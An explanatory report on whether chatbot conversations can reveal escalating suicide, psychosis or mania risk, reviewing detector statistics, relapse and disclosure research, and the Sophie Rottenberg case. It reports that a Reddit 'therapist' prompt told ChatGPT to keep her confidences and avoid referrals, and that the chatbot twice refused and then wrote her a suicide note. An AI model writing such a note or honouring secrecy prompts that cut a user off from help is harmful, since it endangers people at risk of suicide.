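# Recognizing escalating mental health risk from conversations with a chatbot

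## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Escalating mental health risk is a worsening over days or weeks that raises the chance of suicide, self-harm, violence, psychosis or mania. The people around someone often see it before that person does. Suppose a man starts sleeping four hours a night, stops answering his friends and becomes convinced that he has found a flaw in physics that the government wants to hide. His sister notices because she hears him pacing at three in the morning and he has stopped calling on Sundays. He also talks to a chatbot every night, and the question is whether the chatbot could detect the change too.

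Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. Some people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a US survey of adolescents and young adults, found that 19.2% of respondents had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those users had told no one they did. The sister is an outside observer, someone who sees a person's life directly. She knows about the pacing and the missed calls, while the company that runs the chatbot holds a long written record she has probably never seen.

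### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The chatbot noticed" can mean any of four things:

- The signal is present in the text. A signal is anything observable whose presence changes the probability that someone is at risk.
- A detector picks the signal up. A detector is any automated system that flags messages or conversations as risky, whether a small classifier or a large language model.
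- The model responds well in the conversation, for instance by declining to confirm a delusion or by suggesting a crisis line.
- A human being is told.

Success at one of these does not establish success at the next. Chat logs can contain signals of risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 users and found pseudoscientific theories in nine of the logs and talk of AI sentience in nine. Something had already gone wrong for all 19 users, so we cannot tell from their logs how often such signals appear in the chats of people in trouble.

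Warning signs in a conversation are useful only if a system checks for them. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators for a time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

Detecting risk and responding to it are also separate tasks, and sometimes separate systems are designed to handle them. Anthropic runs a small classifier over conversations on Claude.ai, and when it flags possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with links to human support, while Claude writes the reply. The company has published scores for the replies (in tests of longer conversations, two of its late-2025 models responded appropriately 86% and 78% of the time), but the same post includes no accuracy figure for the classifier.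 A good reply also doesn't prove that the system recognized the danger, because a chatbot that answered every sad message gently and mentioned a helpline would do well with many people in crisis without telling them apart from anyone else.

Safer responses are easily taken as evidence of better recognition. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports more safe responses in difficult test conversations and concludes that the model had become better at recognizing when earlier messages changed the meaning of a later one. That may well be right, but a model that had only become more cautious would also have scored higher. OpenAI did check that ordinary chats kept their quality, which is some evidence against that explanation, but this check doesn't measure how often the model mistook safe conversations for dangerous ones.

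The case of Sophie Rottenberg concerns the step to another human being. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. In the fall of 2024 she complained of poor sleep and anxiety, but her parents thought this was because she was between jobs and looking for work. The people around her had weak signals, and they could not read the conversations in which she stated her suicidal thoughts plainly.

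An escalation channel is a way to inform or involve a person when a conversation is flagged. OpenAI has several. For linked teenage accounts, OpenAI says its system and trained human reviewers look for possible danger before it alerts a parent. It notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) reports that since May 2026 the company has also been introducing an option for users to nominate a trusted contact, whom it may alert if the user discusses self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern.

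A channel for alerting parents can exist without working. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, that none produced a timely alert, and that notices came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The dispute is about the channel and leaves open whether a detector flagged the messages but the alert stalled, or nothing flagged them.

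Human review, in which a trained employee reads a flagged conversation before anything further happens, can add delay. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it must review.

### The clinical terms

Suicidal thoughts run from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of ending one's life, and a person with active thoughts may or may not have a plan or the intent to act. The distinction changes any count. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people, most of whom used AI for emotional support at least sometimes. Over the previous year 47.5% had had a passive death wish and 37.1% active suicidal thoughts, and 51.5% had had one or the other. About one respondent in seven, then, had only the passive wish, and a detector built to look for plans would pass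 over them. (Nearly all the respondents had had a psychiatric diagnosis at some point, so these rates say little about chatbot users in general.)

Psychosis is a state in which a person partly loses touch with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or badly disordered thinking. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which tested chatbots with simulated users, describes it in terms closer to what might appear in a conversation: the person finds personal meaning in neutral events, infers threats or hidden intent, and settles on a fixed interpretation when the evidence is unclear.

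A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with conviction despite contrary evidence. It may be grandiose (the man in the example has overturned physics) or persecutory (the government is after him for it). Conviction matters as much as content, but it is hard to judge from a written account. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of clinically experienced raters read 185 written reports of harm linked to chatbots. The raters' agreement on whether delusions were present had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest agreement was limited because the accounts were brief and did not always describe how firmly the person believed. A chatbot log is much longer, but anyone measuring a detector against expert judgment still has to account for disagreement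 among the experts.

Mania is a period of elevated mood and confidence, with more energy, urgency, impulsive decisions and a reduced need for sleep. Healthdirect, an Australian health information service, also includes grandiose ideas in its description, which the Australian Psychological Society cites. A reduced need for sleep is different from insomnia, in which a person wants to sleep but can't. Someone in a manic episode may sleep three hours and feel great. A user who writes "I barely slept" could have either condition, or could be caring for a newborn.

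Insight is a person's awareness that their own mental state has changed or is disordered. It comes in degrees, and its loss is the main reason outside observers matter. Of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, 95 came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight appeared in 60% of the second-hand reports and 22% of the first-hand ones. This is roughly what one would expect if people who have lost insight cannot report it, but the researchers point out that the second-hand reports may also describe more severe or more conspicuous cases. All of the reports came through a support group's website from people who had chosen to report harm, so the gap is consistent with others noticing first but doesn't show how often they do.

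People can also regain insight, and not always with a relative's help. Fortune (2025) reported that Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent around three weeks in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT and then came out of it with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

### The statistical terms

An invented example illustrates the terms used to evaluate a detector. A detector checks 1,000 people, of whom 20 are truly at risk. The base rate, how common the risk is among everyone checked, is 2%. The detector flags 18 of the 20 people at risk, so its sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom it flags, is 90%. It leaves 931 of the other 980 people unflagged, so its specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged, is 95%.

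| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are truly at risk. Here it is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. The other 49 flags are false alarms. So a detector that is right about 90% of the people at risk and 95% of everyone else is still wrong about nearly three in four of the people it flags. In general:

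positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 people are at risk, the same detector would flag 180 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800. Its positive predictive value would rise to about 82%, only because risk is more common there. So a positive predictive value from one group of people does not carry over to another, and a published "accuracy" means little unless the reader knows how common the risk was in the test.

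Computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". OpenAI uses these terms in a footnote to its figures, where it says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

### How common the signals are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the totals at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The two groups may overlap, since some users show signs of more than one kind of risk.

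OpenAI produced these numbers by counting the people whose conversations its detector flagged under the company's own written definitions. It did not interview a sample of users or check their medical records. The percentages therefore don't independently measure how many users are suicidal or psychotic, and nobody can use them to test how good the detector is. The count misses people who never type what they are thinking, and it may include some who were writing fiction or asking on behalf of a friend. Such false positives are a serious problem when a condition is very rare. A detector with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, which is more than the entire 0.07%. OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

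The definition used can greatly change such a number. McBain, a health policy researcher at RAND, and colleagues used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026) reports that 0.21% concerned mental health if that meant a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% if any mental health content counted, a 23-fold difference. Unlike OpenAI, they published a check of their classifier against human readers. On 370 conversations, it had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 67%. At that specificity, the classifier would wrongly flag about 5% of unrelated conversations, which is close to the entire 4.90%. The check was small and the true specificity could be somewhat higher, but the broad estimate deserves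 caution.

This estimate is newer and more independent than OpenAI's but cannot replace it. OpenAI counted users, while McBain and colleagues counted conversations about mental health in general, most of which involve nothing close to a crisis.

OpenAI does not seem to have updated its figures, although Platformer hoped in 2025 for new data within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence estimate, and neither did the company's May post on context. If the 2025 shares still held at 900 million users, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It is unknown whether the shares still hold, because the models and the people using them have changed since then.

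## What family, friends and clinicians notice before a crisis

An outside observer seems well placed to see escalating risk early. The sister in the example has known her brother for decades, so she can compare how he is this month with how he usually is. She sees what he does as well as what he says, including things he would never think to mention. She can also notice a change when psychosis or mania keeps him from seeing that he is unwell.

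In *Perception of risk of relapse among patients* (2023), Yu, Sun and colleagues interviewed 22 people in China with schizophrenia, an illness in which psychosis often returns. Most of those who had had a single episode did not realize at the time that they were ill, but a relative or someone else around them did. One patient who had relapsed sometimes felt out of control but did not recognize this as illness, while the family did and took the patient to the hospital. The study included only people who had reached treatment, so it leaves out those whose families missed the signs and who never got care.

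Some clinicians have included outside observers in their monitoring. Birchwood, Smith and colleagues (1989), in *Predicting relapse in schizophrenia*, tested the Early Signs Scale, a questionnaire in which patients report changes in how they feel and an observer, often a relative, reports changes in how they behave. In a small pilot, the scale predicted relapse with an overall accuracy of 79%, and the observers' reports made up for some patients' loss of insight.

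A patient who reports no symptoms may be hiding them. For *Perspectives of patients, carers and mental health staff on early warning signs*, Allan, Bradstreet and colleagues (2019) ran focus groups with 149 patients, carers and staff in Glasgow and Melbourne. Some patients kept quiet about early warning signs because they feared staff would send them back to the hospital. When staff saw signs that a patient had not mentioned, they tended to assume that the patient lacked insight and was at higher risk of relapse. They may often have been right, but a patient who recognized the signs and was afraid to report them would have looked much the same to staff.

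### How long before a relapse people notice

The best-known figures come from Herz and Melville, who interviewed 145 patients with chronic schizophrenia and 80 family members for *Relapse in schizophrenia* (1980). Most of them remembered a period before the relapse when the patient slept badly, had trouble concentrating, lost appetite and felt depressed. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* (Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues, 2013) reports that about half of the patients and 68% of the relatives put the first noticeable symptoms at least a week before the relapse, but 11% of the families said they had less than a day's warning.

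The gap between 50% and 68% is only weak evidence that relatives notice first, because there were 65 more patients than relatives, and patients with an involved family may differ from those without one.

Birchwood's group found a longer warning period, with 75% of relatives noticing changes two to four weeks before relapse, according to Emsley and colleagues. Emsley's team followed 33 people who stopped antipsychotic medication after treatment for a first episode of psychosis, and almost all relapsed within three years. Their caregivers later estimated that psychosis returned an average of 16 days after the first recognizable symptom, though for several patients it took only days.

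The clinic records, by contrast, showed no gradual worsening before relapse. Because patients relapse at different times, averaging everyone's scores at, say, month six can hide a decline that happens just before each relapse. The researchers therefore lined up the records by counting backwards from each person's relapse, but they still found that patients were in remission up to and including their last visit before it.

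These two findings are compatible. A 16-day warning period can begin and end between monthly visits, and the caregivers, unlike the clinic, saw the patient during that time. Emsley and colleagues suggest that more frequent visits, or questionnaires designed to pick up subtle changes, might have revealed something earlier. But they concluded that clinicians in ordinary practice could not rely on early warning signs to prevent a full relapse.

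All of these studies concern people who already had a diagnosis, and most of their relatives had lived through at least one episode. A first episode usually builds up more slowly, over months or years. Hambrecht's *Emerging Psychosis and the Family* (2012) describes an early phase that can consist of several years of non-psychotic symptoms and growing distress for both the patient and the family. The family has more time to notice changes but no earlier episode to compare them with. The two-to-four-week figure should therefore be applied with care to a chatbot user who is developing psychosis for the first time.

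### How reliable the signs are

Asking relatives what came before a relapse shows how often warning signs precede one, but not how often the same signs, such as a week of bad sleep and low mood that anyone can have, appear without a relapse following.

*Prospective study of prodromal symptoms in schizophrenic relapse* (1985) partly avoided the problem of relying on memory. It covered 47 relapses and found that clinicians who used reports from patients and families could identify the early symptoms as they occurred. Because all 47 cases ended in relapse, it provides little evidence about how often such symptoms appear without a relapse following.

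Other researchers have compared patients who relapsed with patients who did not. *Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs* (Allan, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a review of such studies. The review found that early signs predicted relapse with a median sensitivity of 61% (range 10% to 80%) and a median specificity of 81% (range 38% to 100%). Some of this variation is probably because researchers counted different signs and checked for them at different intervals.

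Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients will relapse over some period. With the median sensitivity and specificity, a check for early warning signs would correctly flag 122 of them and wrongly flag 152 of the other 800. About 45% of its flags would be correct (its positive predictive value), even in a group where one in five patients will relapse. The two medians may come from different studies, so an actual check may not perform exactly like this. In a study of 60 people in remission after a first episode, Emsley and colleagues similarly found that the Early Signs Scale had adequate sensitivity but poor specificity and positive predictive value.

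Still, these figures don't show that relatives are poor observers. Most of the studies scored a checklist, and a relative who knows that her brother always sleeps badly in December can disregard a bad week that would count on a checklist. Nobody seems to have measured how much such knowledge improves specificity, even though it is the main advantage people claim for outside observers.

### What relatives see and what patients feel

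Relatives and patients notice partly different things. Hambrecht and Hafner (1997), in *Sensitivity and specificity of relatives' reports on the early course of schizophrenia*, compared the accounts of 171 patients, interviewed after their psychosis had passed, with those of people close to them. The pairs agreed well about substance abuse, suicidal behavior, failures as a parent or spouse, and paranoid delusions. An earlier report from the same project, *Beginning schizophrenia observed by significant others* (1994), explains that these are mostly abnormal behaviors that another person can easily see.

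Relatives often missed changes in perception and disordered thinking. They also reported depression or anxiety in many cases where the patient reported none. The researchers took the patient's account as the standard, but patients can be wrong about their own past, so the relatives may have been right in some of the cases where the two accounts differed. Hambrecht and Hafner concluded that relatives' reports are helpful but should be used with caution.

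Clinicians can miss the inner changes too. Eisner, Drake and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing early signs and basic symptoms as methods for predicting psychotic relapse*, asked people in the UK who had recently relapsed about subtle disturbances of experience, such as sounds becoming intrusive or speech becoming hard to follow. Sixteen of 21 patients described at least one that had begun or worsened before the relapse, but only one of the 21 had any recorded in the case notes. The researchers checked only the warning signs and crisis plans in the notes, so some clinicians may have known more than they wrote there.

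When an interviewer went through a list, 70% of patients mentioned these experiences, compared with 35% when the questions were open. Many had also had such experiences at times when no relapse followed, so the experiences are a weak signal on their own. Some people also have no one close to them who could notice a change. Of the 23 people interviewed in the same study, 11 lived alone and eight had no contact with family or carers.

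Mania shows the split between conduct and inner experience more clearly. Frank, Ryan and colleagues (1996), in *Prodromal and residual symptoms in bipolar I disorder*, asked 74 patients with bipolar disorder, an illness of recurrent mania and depression, what came before their episodes, and put the same questions to 45 relatives. Most of the patients (87%) could name early symptoms of mania, and patients and relatives agreed strongly about the early phase overall. But they emphasized different things, as the breakdown in Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues' review *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder* (2020) shows:

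| Type of early symptom | Before mania: patients | Before mania: relatives | Before depression: patients | Before depression: relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking (e.g. poor concentration) | 35% | 18% | 31% | 33% |
| Behavior (e.g. more talkative, or quiet) | 22% | 47% | 10% | 13% |
| Sleep, appetite and energy | 22% | 13% | 23% | 27% |
| Mood (e.g. feeling high, or crying) | 15% | 17% | 20% | 18% |

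The review presents these figures as percentages of people, but each column adds up to somewhat less than 100%, so they are more likely shares of all the symptoms each group named. Patients and relatives gave almost the same account of the period before depression. Before mania, nearly half of the symptoms relatives named were behavioral, while patients most often named changes in their thinking.

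Few patients were studied, and they were recalling past episodes. Someone who can describe the start of a manic episode a year later may not have recognized it at the time, so the 87% figure doesn't show that most people can recognize their own mania as it begins.

The warning period for mania is about as short as for psychosis. In most of the studies that Andrade-González and colleagues reviewed, the early signs of a relapse into mania or hypomania, a milder form of mania, lasted 7 to 30 days on average. One study in the review found that when patients slept less, they tended to shift into hypomania or mania the next day. A relative who lives with the patient may be more likely to notice such a change than a friend who calls once a week.

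### How often people say that they are suicidal

Suicidal thoughts are harder for other people to see than mania. Someone can have them and still behave much as usual, so observers depend heavily on the person telling them.

Fewer than half of people who have suicidal thoughts or have attempted suicide (45.9%) tell anyone, according to *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, in which Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues pooled 94 samples with more than a million participants. The share was lower among people who died by suicide than in samples of the general community. Among people with suicidal thoughts in the past month, which matter most for noticing a crisis, an estimated 38% had told someone, according to Hallford's summary in Healthed, *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*.

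*The communication of suicidal intentions* (Pompili, Belvederi Murri and colleagues, 2016) covers only people who had died by suicide. Across 36 studies and 14,601 deaths, 44.5% had communicated their intention to someone. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because of how the studies defined communication. Results also varied widely between studies. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* cites one in which only 27% of the people who died had not talked about their suicidal thoughts with a confidant.

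Many people with suicidal thoughts don't tell the professionals they see. According to *Suicidal ideation and subsequent completed suicide*, almost 90% of people who die by suicide contact a health care professional in the three months before, but only 22% of those who saw one in their last four weeks expressed suicidal intent. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed young people about whether they had told their mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts, and 191 of the 490 whose answers appear in the results had not. Sophie Rottenberg also kept hers from her therapist.

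*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter design, pooling 71 studies that assessed people for suicidal thoughts while they were alive and excluding studies that reconstructed those thoughts after a death. About 60% of the people who later died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. In non-psychiatric settings, such as primary care, the figure was 78%.

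It would be a mistake to read this as 60% denying thoughts they had. The cohort studies followed people for an average of nine years, and many of those who died may not have been suicidal on the day somebody asked. Others may never have faced a direct question. What the result does show is that a "no" at one appointment gives little reassurance about the years that follow. (A "yes" is also a poor guide to who will die, since most people who express suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.)

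In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had not disclosed them, and this group was more likely to have few social contacts. So people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts often also have few people around them who might notice the risk without being told.

Asking directly seems to help, at least with children. *Prevalence of suicidal ideation and self-harm behaviours in children* (Geoffroy, Bouchard and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of children aged 12 and under. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarizes mental health research, the rate of suicidal thoughts was 10.9% when researchers interviewed children alone and 10.4% when a parent was present, but only 4.7% when parents answered for them. These rates come from different groups of children, which could explain some of the gap. But children's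 own answers were almost the same with or without a parent present, which suggests that many parents were unaware of thoughts their child would have admitted to if asked.

### Noticing a change and understanding it

Even when people see a change, they may not know what it means. Hofmann and Wagner (2023), in *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, interviewed 15 women in Germany who had lost a brother, son, partner or father to suicide 3 to 12 months earlier. This kind of study, called a psychological autopsy, reconstructs a person's last weeks from the accounts of those who knew them. Thirteen of the women had noticed changes but had not taken them as warnings of suicide, and only two had suspected it.

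The changes were often large. Many of the men had withdrawn, become irritable or slept badly, and some had suddenly quit a job or ended a relationship. But in the last days the men often seemed calmer and more cheerful, and their relatives took this as recovery after a bad period. One man cleaned his car and his basement, which he would not normally have done, and his family was pleased. Because they knew his usual behavior, they saw at once that this was different, and they wrongly concluded that he was getting better.

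Even women who were told directly did not always expect suicide. Seven of the men had never spoken of suicide, three had hinted at it and five had said directly that they had suicidal thoughts. Since only two of the 15 women suspected suicide, at least three of the five who heard a direct statement did not expect the man to act on it. One said she had never taken it completely seriously.

Hofmann, Springer and Wagner (2025), in *The role of informal caregivers in suicide prevention for men*, used the same 15 interviews to examine what the women had worried about. About half had been worried in a general way. Three felt reassured because the man was in therapy, and two because he kept saying he was fine. Four had told him or others about their fears, and all four felt that this made no difference to him.

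In *Suicide warning signs that are challenging to recognize*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024) interviewed the parents of 36 South Korean adolescents who had died by suicide. The parents reported that 29 of the adolescents had shown warning signs to their families in the year before they died. Yet half of the parents said that their child had been satisfied with school, and teachers had seen no behavior problems. Teachers may have nothing to notice when a student is coping at school.

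All of these interviews are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. A parent who has lost a child searches the past for an explanation, and a remark that meant little at the time can come to look like a warning. Interviewers can unintentionally add to this bias, as when Lee's team gave parents examples of warning signs and then asked whether their child had shown any. Neither study had a comparison group. Many men clean their cars or quit their jobs without being in danger, and the researchers did not interview their families. So neither 29 out of 36 nor 13 out of 15 can be used as the sensitivity of warning signs. The relapse studies that relied on relatives' memories have the same weakness.

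Hindsight is less of a problem for the finding that 13 of the 15 women said they had not understood what they saw, since hindsight would, if anything, have made them feel they had known all along. Some may have said this to protect themselves from guilt, and the 15 volunteered through social media and bereavement groups, so they are not a representative sample. Still, noticing that someone has changed appears to be a different ability from understanding what the change means, and knowing a person well mainly helps with noticing.

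Yu and colleagues found that families who were confused by a first episode recognized the early signs more quickly and accurately after a relapse. One carer in the Glasgow and Melbourne focus groups, who had watched her sister's illness for about thirty years, said that she recognized the signs. But many carers in the groups felt that staff did not value what they knew. One described calling to say she was really worried about her son and being told that he was doing really well. Some carers who recognized a relapse were also reluctant to involve services because they feared that a forced hospital stay would harm their relative and the relationship.

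It is less clear whether people can learn the signs from training rather than from living through an episode. Many services already teach patients and families to recognize early warning signs of schizophrenia. But the National Elf Service's *Cochrane review cannot support training to recognise early signs of recurrence* reports that the evidence from trials was too low in quality for a systematic review to recommend the training.

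## What a text conversation reveals and what it leaves out

The sister in the example sees her brother's behavior but not his chats, while the chatbot's record contains only what he types and when. Signal by signal, the two viewpoints compare like this:

| Signal | Chatbot's record | Outside observer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement of suicidal thoughts | Present if the user types it | Heard only if the person tells them |
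| Indirect remarks | Exact wording | Heard in passing, easy to forget |
| Recurring themes, such as a fixed suspicion | Visible across saved chats | Noticeable over weeks of talking |
| Loosened coherence | In unedited typing | In speech |
| Hour, length and frequency of messages | Exact | Mostly hidden |
| Sleep | Guessed from message times, or mentioned | Noticed by people in the same home |
| Appearance and eating | Only if mentioned | Visible in person |
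| Spending and missed work | Only if mentioned | Known to family or colleagues, sometimes late |
| Medication | Only if the user brings it up | Known to some relatives and clinicians |
| Past self-harm | Only if mentioned | Often known to family or clinicians |
| Tone of voice | Absent from typing | Heard |
| Other people's accounts | Only as the user retells them | Can ask them directly |

Even someone who sees the person often, as described in the right-hand column, can miss what happens on a screen. In the interviews by Hofmann and Wagner, five of the 15 men had put their affairs in order before they died, for example by canceling accounts or moving money to relatives, and their families found out only afterwards. A chatbot might have detected some of this if a man had asked it for help with the paperwork, but someone moving abroad might ask for the same help.

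### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Text has its clearest advantage when someone types what they have told nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg did this while people who cared about her were paying close attention. She moved in with her parents in the fall of 2024. NPR reports that her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. He helped her find a therapist, and both parents put her in touch with doctors about her physical symptoms. She first used the word "depression" around Thanksgiving.

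By then she had been confiding in ChatGPT, using a prompt popular on Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. According to the television station WKBW, the prompt instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. Her parents saw that she had been on her phone in the mornings but did not realize she was spending hours chatting.

Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, published some of the messages in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Around early November, Rottenberg wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but really did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. She also wrote that she was not being truthful with her therapist, had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts, and did not plan to tell anyone. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone,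 and at other times it suggested professional help and 988, the US crisis line, despite the prompt.

In December she did tell her parents that she was suicidal, but she described it as temporary, told them not to worry and said she was committed to living. She had no history of mental illness, and her family, doctors and therapist found this believable. She died in early February 2025. Rottenberg's best friend and Reiley then went through her phone, outgoing mail, voice memos and journals, as Reiley told The Times in *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025). The friend didn't think to check ChatGPT until July, when she found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

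Her parents had heard a much milder disclosure than the one in the log. They did not know that she had named a time, that she had been having these thoughts for weeks or that her therapist was hearing a false account. Even a simple detector could have flagged the November message. She also asked for a suicide note, which the chatbot twice refused to write and then wrote. These messages were scattered through a log that was mostly about recipes, cover letters and other ordinary tasks, so a detector that sampled only a few pages could have missed them.

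The case became public partly because the log was so explicit and someone found it. The case doesn't show how often people who die by suicide have first told a chatbot that they were suicidal.

### Indirect remarks and choice of words

Many people never make a statement as plain as Rottenberg's. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) lists feeling like a burden on others and feeling disconnected from them among the indirect signals. Such remarks are ambiguous. Some of the men in the German interviews had said things like "I can't do this anymore", which people also say about a job or a tax return. The primer identifies past self-harm and suicide attempts as the strongest predictors of future risk, and a chatbot can't know about these unless the user mentions them.

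Researchers have also looked for signals in how people write, whatever the topic. The best-known marker of depression is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Another is absolutist language, such as "always" and "totally".

The most direct test on chatbot users is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026). It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in a questionnaire about their depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms used about 31 first-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words, compared with 25 for the others. They also used more absolutist words (4.3 per 1,000 compared with 3.7).

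These averages differ, but the two groups overlap so much that the markers are of little use for assessing any one person. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict who had at least moderate symptoms from language alone, their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.591. This means it would score a randomly chosen person with such symptoms above a randomly chosen person without them about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier found 49% of the people with symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34% had symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants. They concluded that the signal was too weak for screening.

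Other researchers have replicated the pronoun finding only in part. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* reports it among young people using a German counseling service by messenger, a setting fairly close to a chatbot. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found it when students recalled bad memories but not when they recalled good ones. *Me, myself, and I* reports the same pattern in patients with anorexia and in people without depression, but it did not replicate in two samples of depressed patients.

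The marker may not work equally well for everyone either. Rai and colleagues could predict depression from the Facebook posts of White users but not from those of Black users. De Freitas (2024) replied in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that people who fear being judged may keep such feelings out of public posts and express them in private. Researchers could test this with chatbot conversations, which are private, but Sehgal's study included only 12 Black people with at least moderate symptoms, too few to settle the question.

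A marker that distinguishes depressed people from others may also stay the same as a person gets worse. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* (Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues, 2025) studied 992 Reddit users who said they had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable moods and self-harm. Users who wrote "I" more often, or used more absolutist words, also disclosed recent suicidal thoughts or behavior more often, although the correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.11). But neither marker changed significantly in the same users' posts over the three weeks before and after 159 such disclosures.

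People used more anxiety-related words roughly two weeks before a disclosure, and more swear words and words about sadness in the final week. Most of the disclosures concerned suicidal thoughts rather than attempts, and the researchers could use only cases where people had kept posting.

*Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used data from phones and wearable devices. In one, 33 people who had attempted suicide supplied their old text messages. Over the two weeks before an attempt, angry words increased and positive words decreased more steeply than at other times, while self-focused words did not reliably distinguish those weeks from others. Entwistle and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in anger or positive emotion before disclosures.

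Both studies suggest that rising use of "I" is a poor warning sign, but their results differ on which emotional words to watch. They also measured different events in different people, and the result for anger in the text messages only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). A detector built around any one of these word categories would rely on a finding that may not replicate.

### Loosened coherence

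In psychosis, a person's thoughts can become so loosely connected that a listener struggles to follow them. Software seems well suited to detecting this, and early results were encouraging. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia* describes a study in which reduced coherence and other features of speech predicted with 79% accuracy which people at high risk would develop psychosis.

Many of these studies measured coherence by how similar in meaning neighboring words are. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. "A fox jumped over the tree" scores 0.160 on one such measure, while the scrambled "fox tree jumped over the a" scores 0.194, so the nonsense appears more coherent.

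He and colleagues then compared 131 automated measures with human ratings of more than 6,000 texts in English, Danish and Chinese. Only six measures tracked the ratings in all three languages, and all did so weakly. The average similarity between neighboring words was not one of the six.

The human raters did better. They rated picture descriptions by 94 English speakers without knowing who was ill. The 29 people in a first episode of psychosis were clearly less coherent than the 29 healthy speakers, and the 18 with chronic schizophrenia were somewhat less coherent. The 18 at high risk did not differ significantly from the healthy group, although a modest difference could go undetected in a group that small. This is discouraging for early warning, because the high-risk group is the one a detector would most need to recognize.

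These participants were also speaking, while chatbot users mostly type and can reread a sentence before sending it. The less coherent speakers in the study tended to have more severe delusions, but a person can state a delusion in orderly prose. The man in the example might send the chatbot a numbered list of reasons why the government is hiding his discovery.

### Message times as a stand-in for sleep

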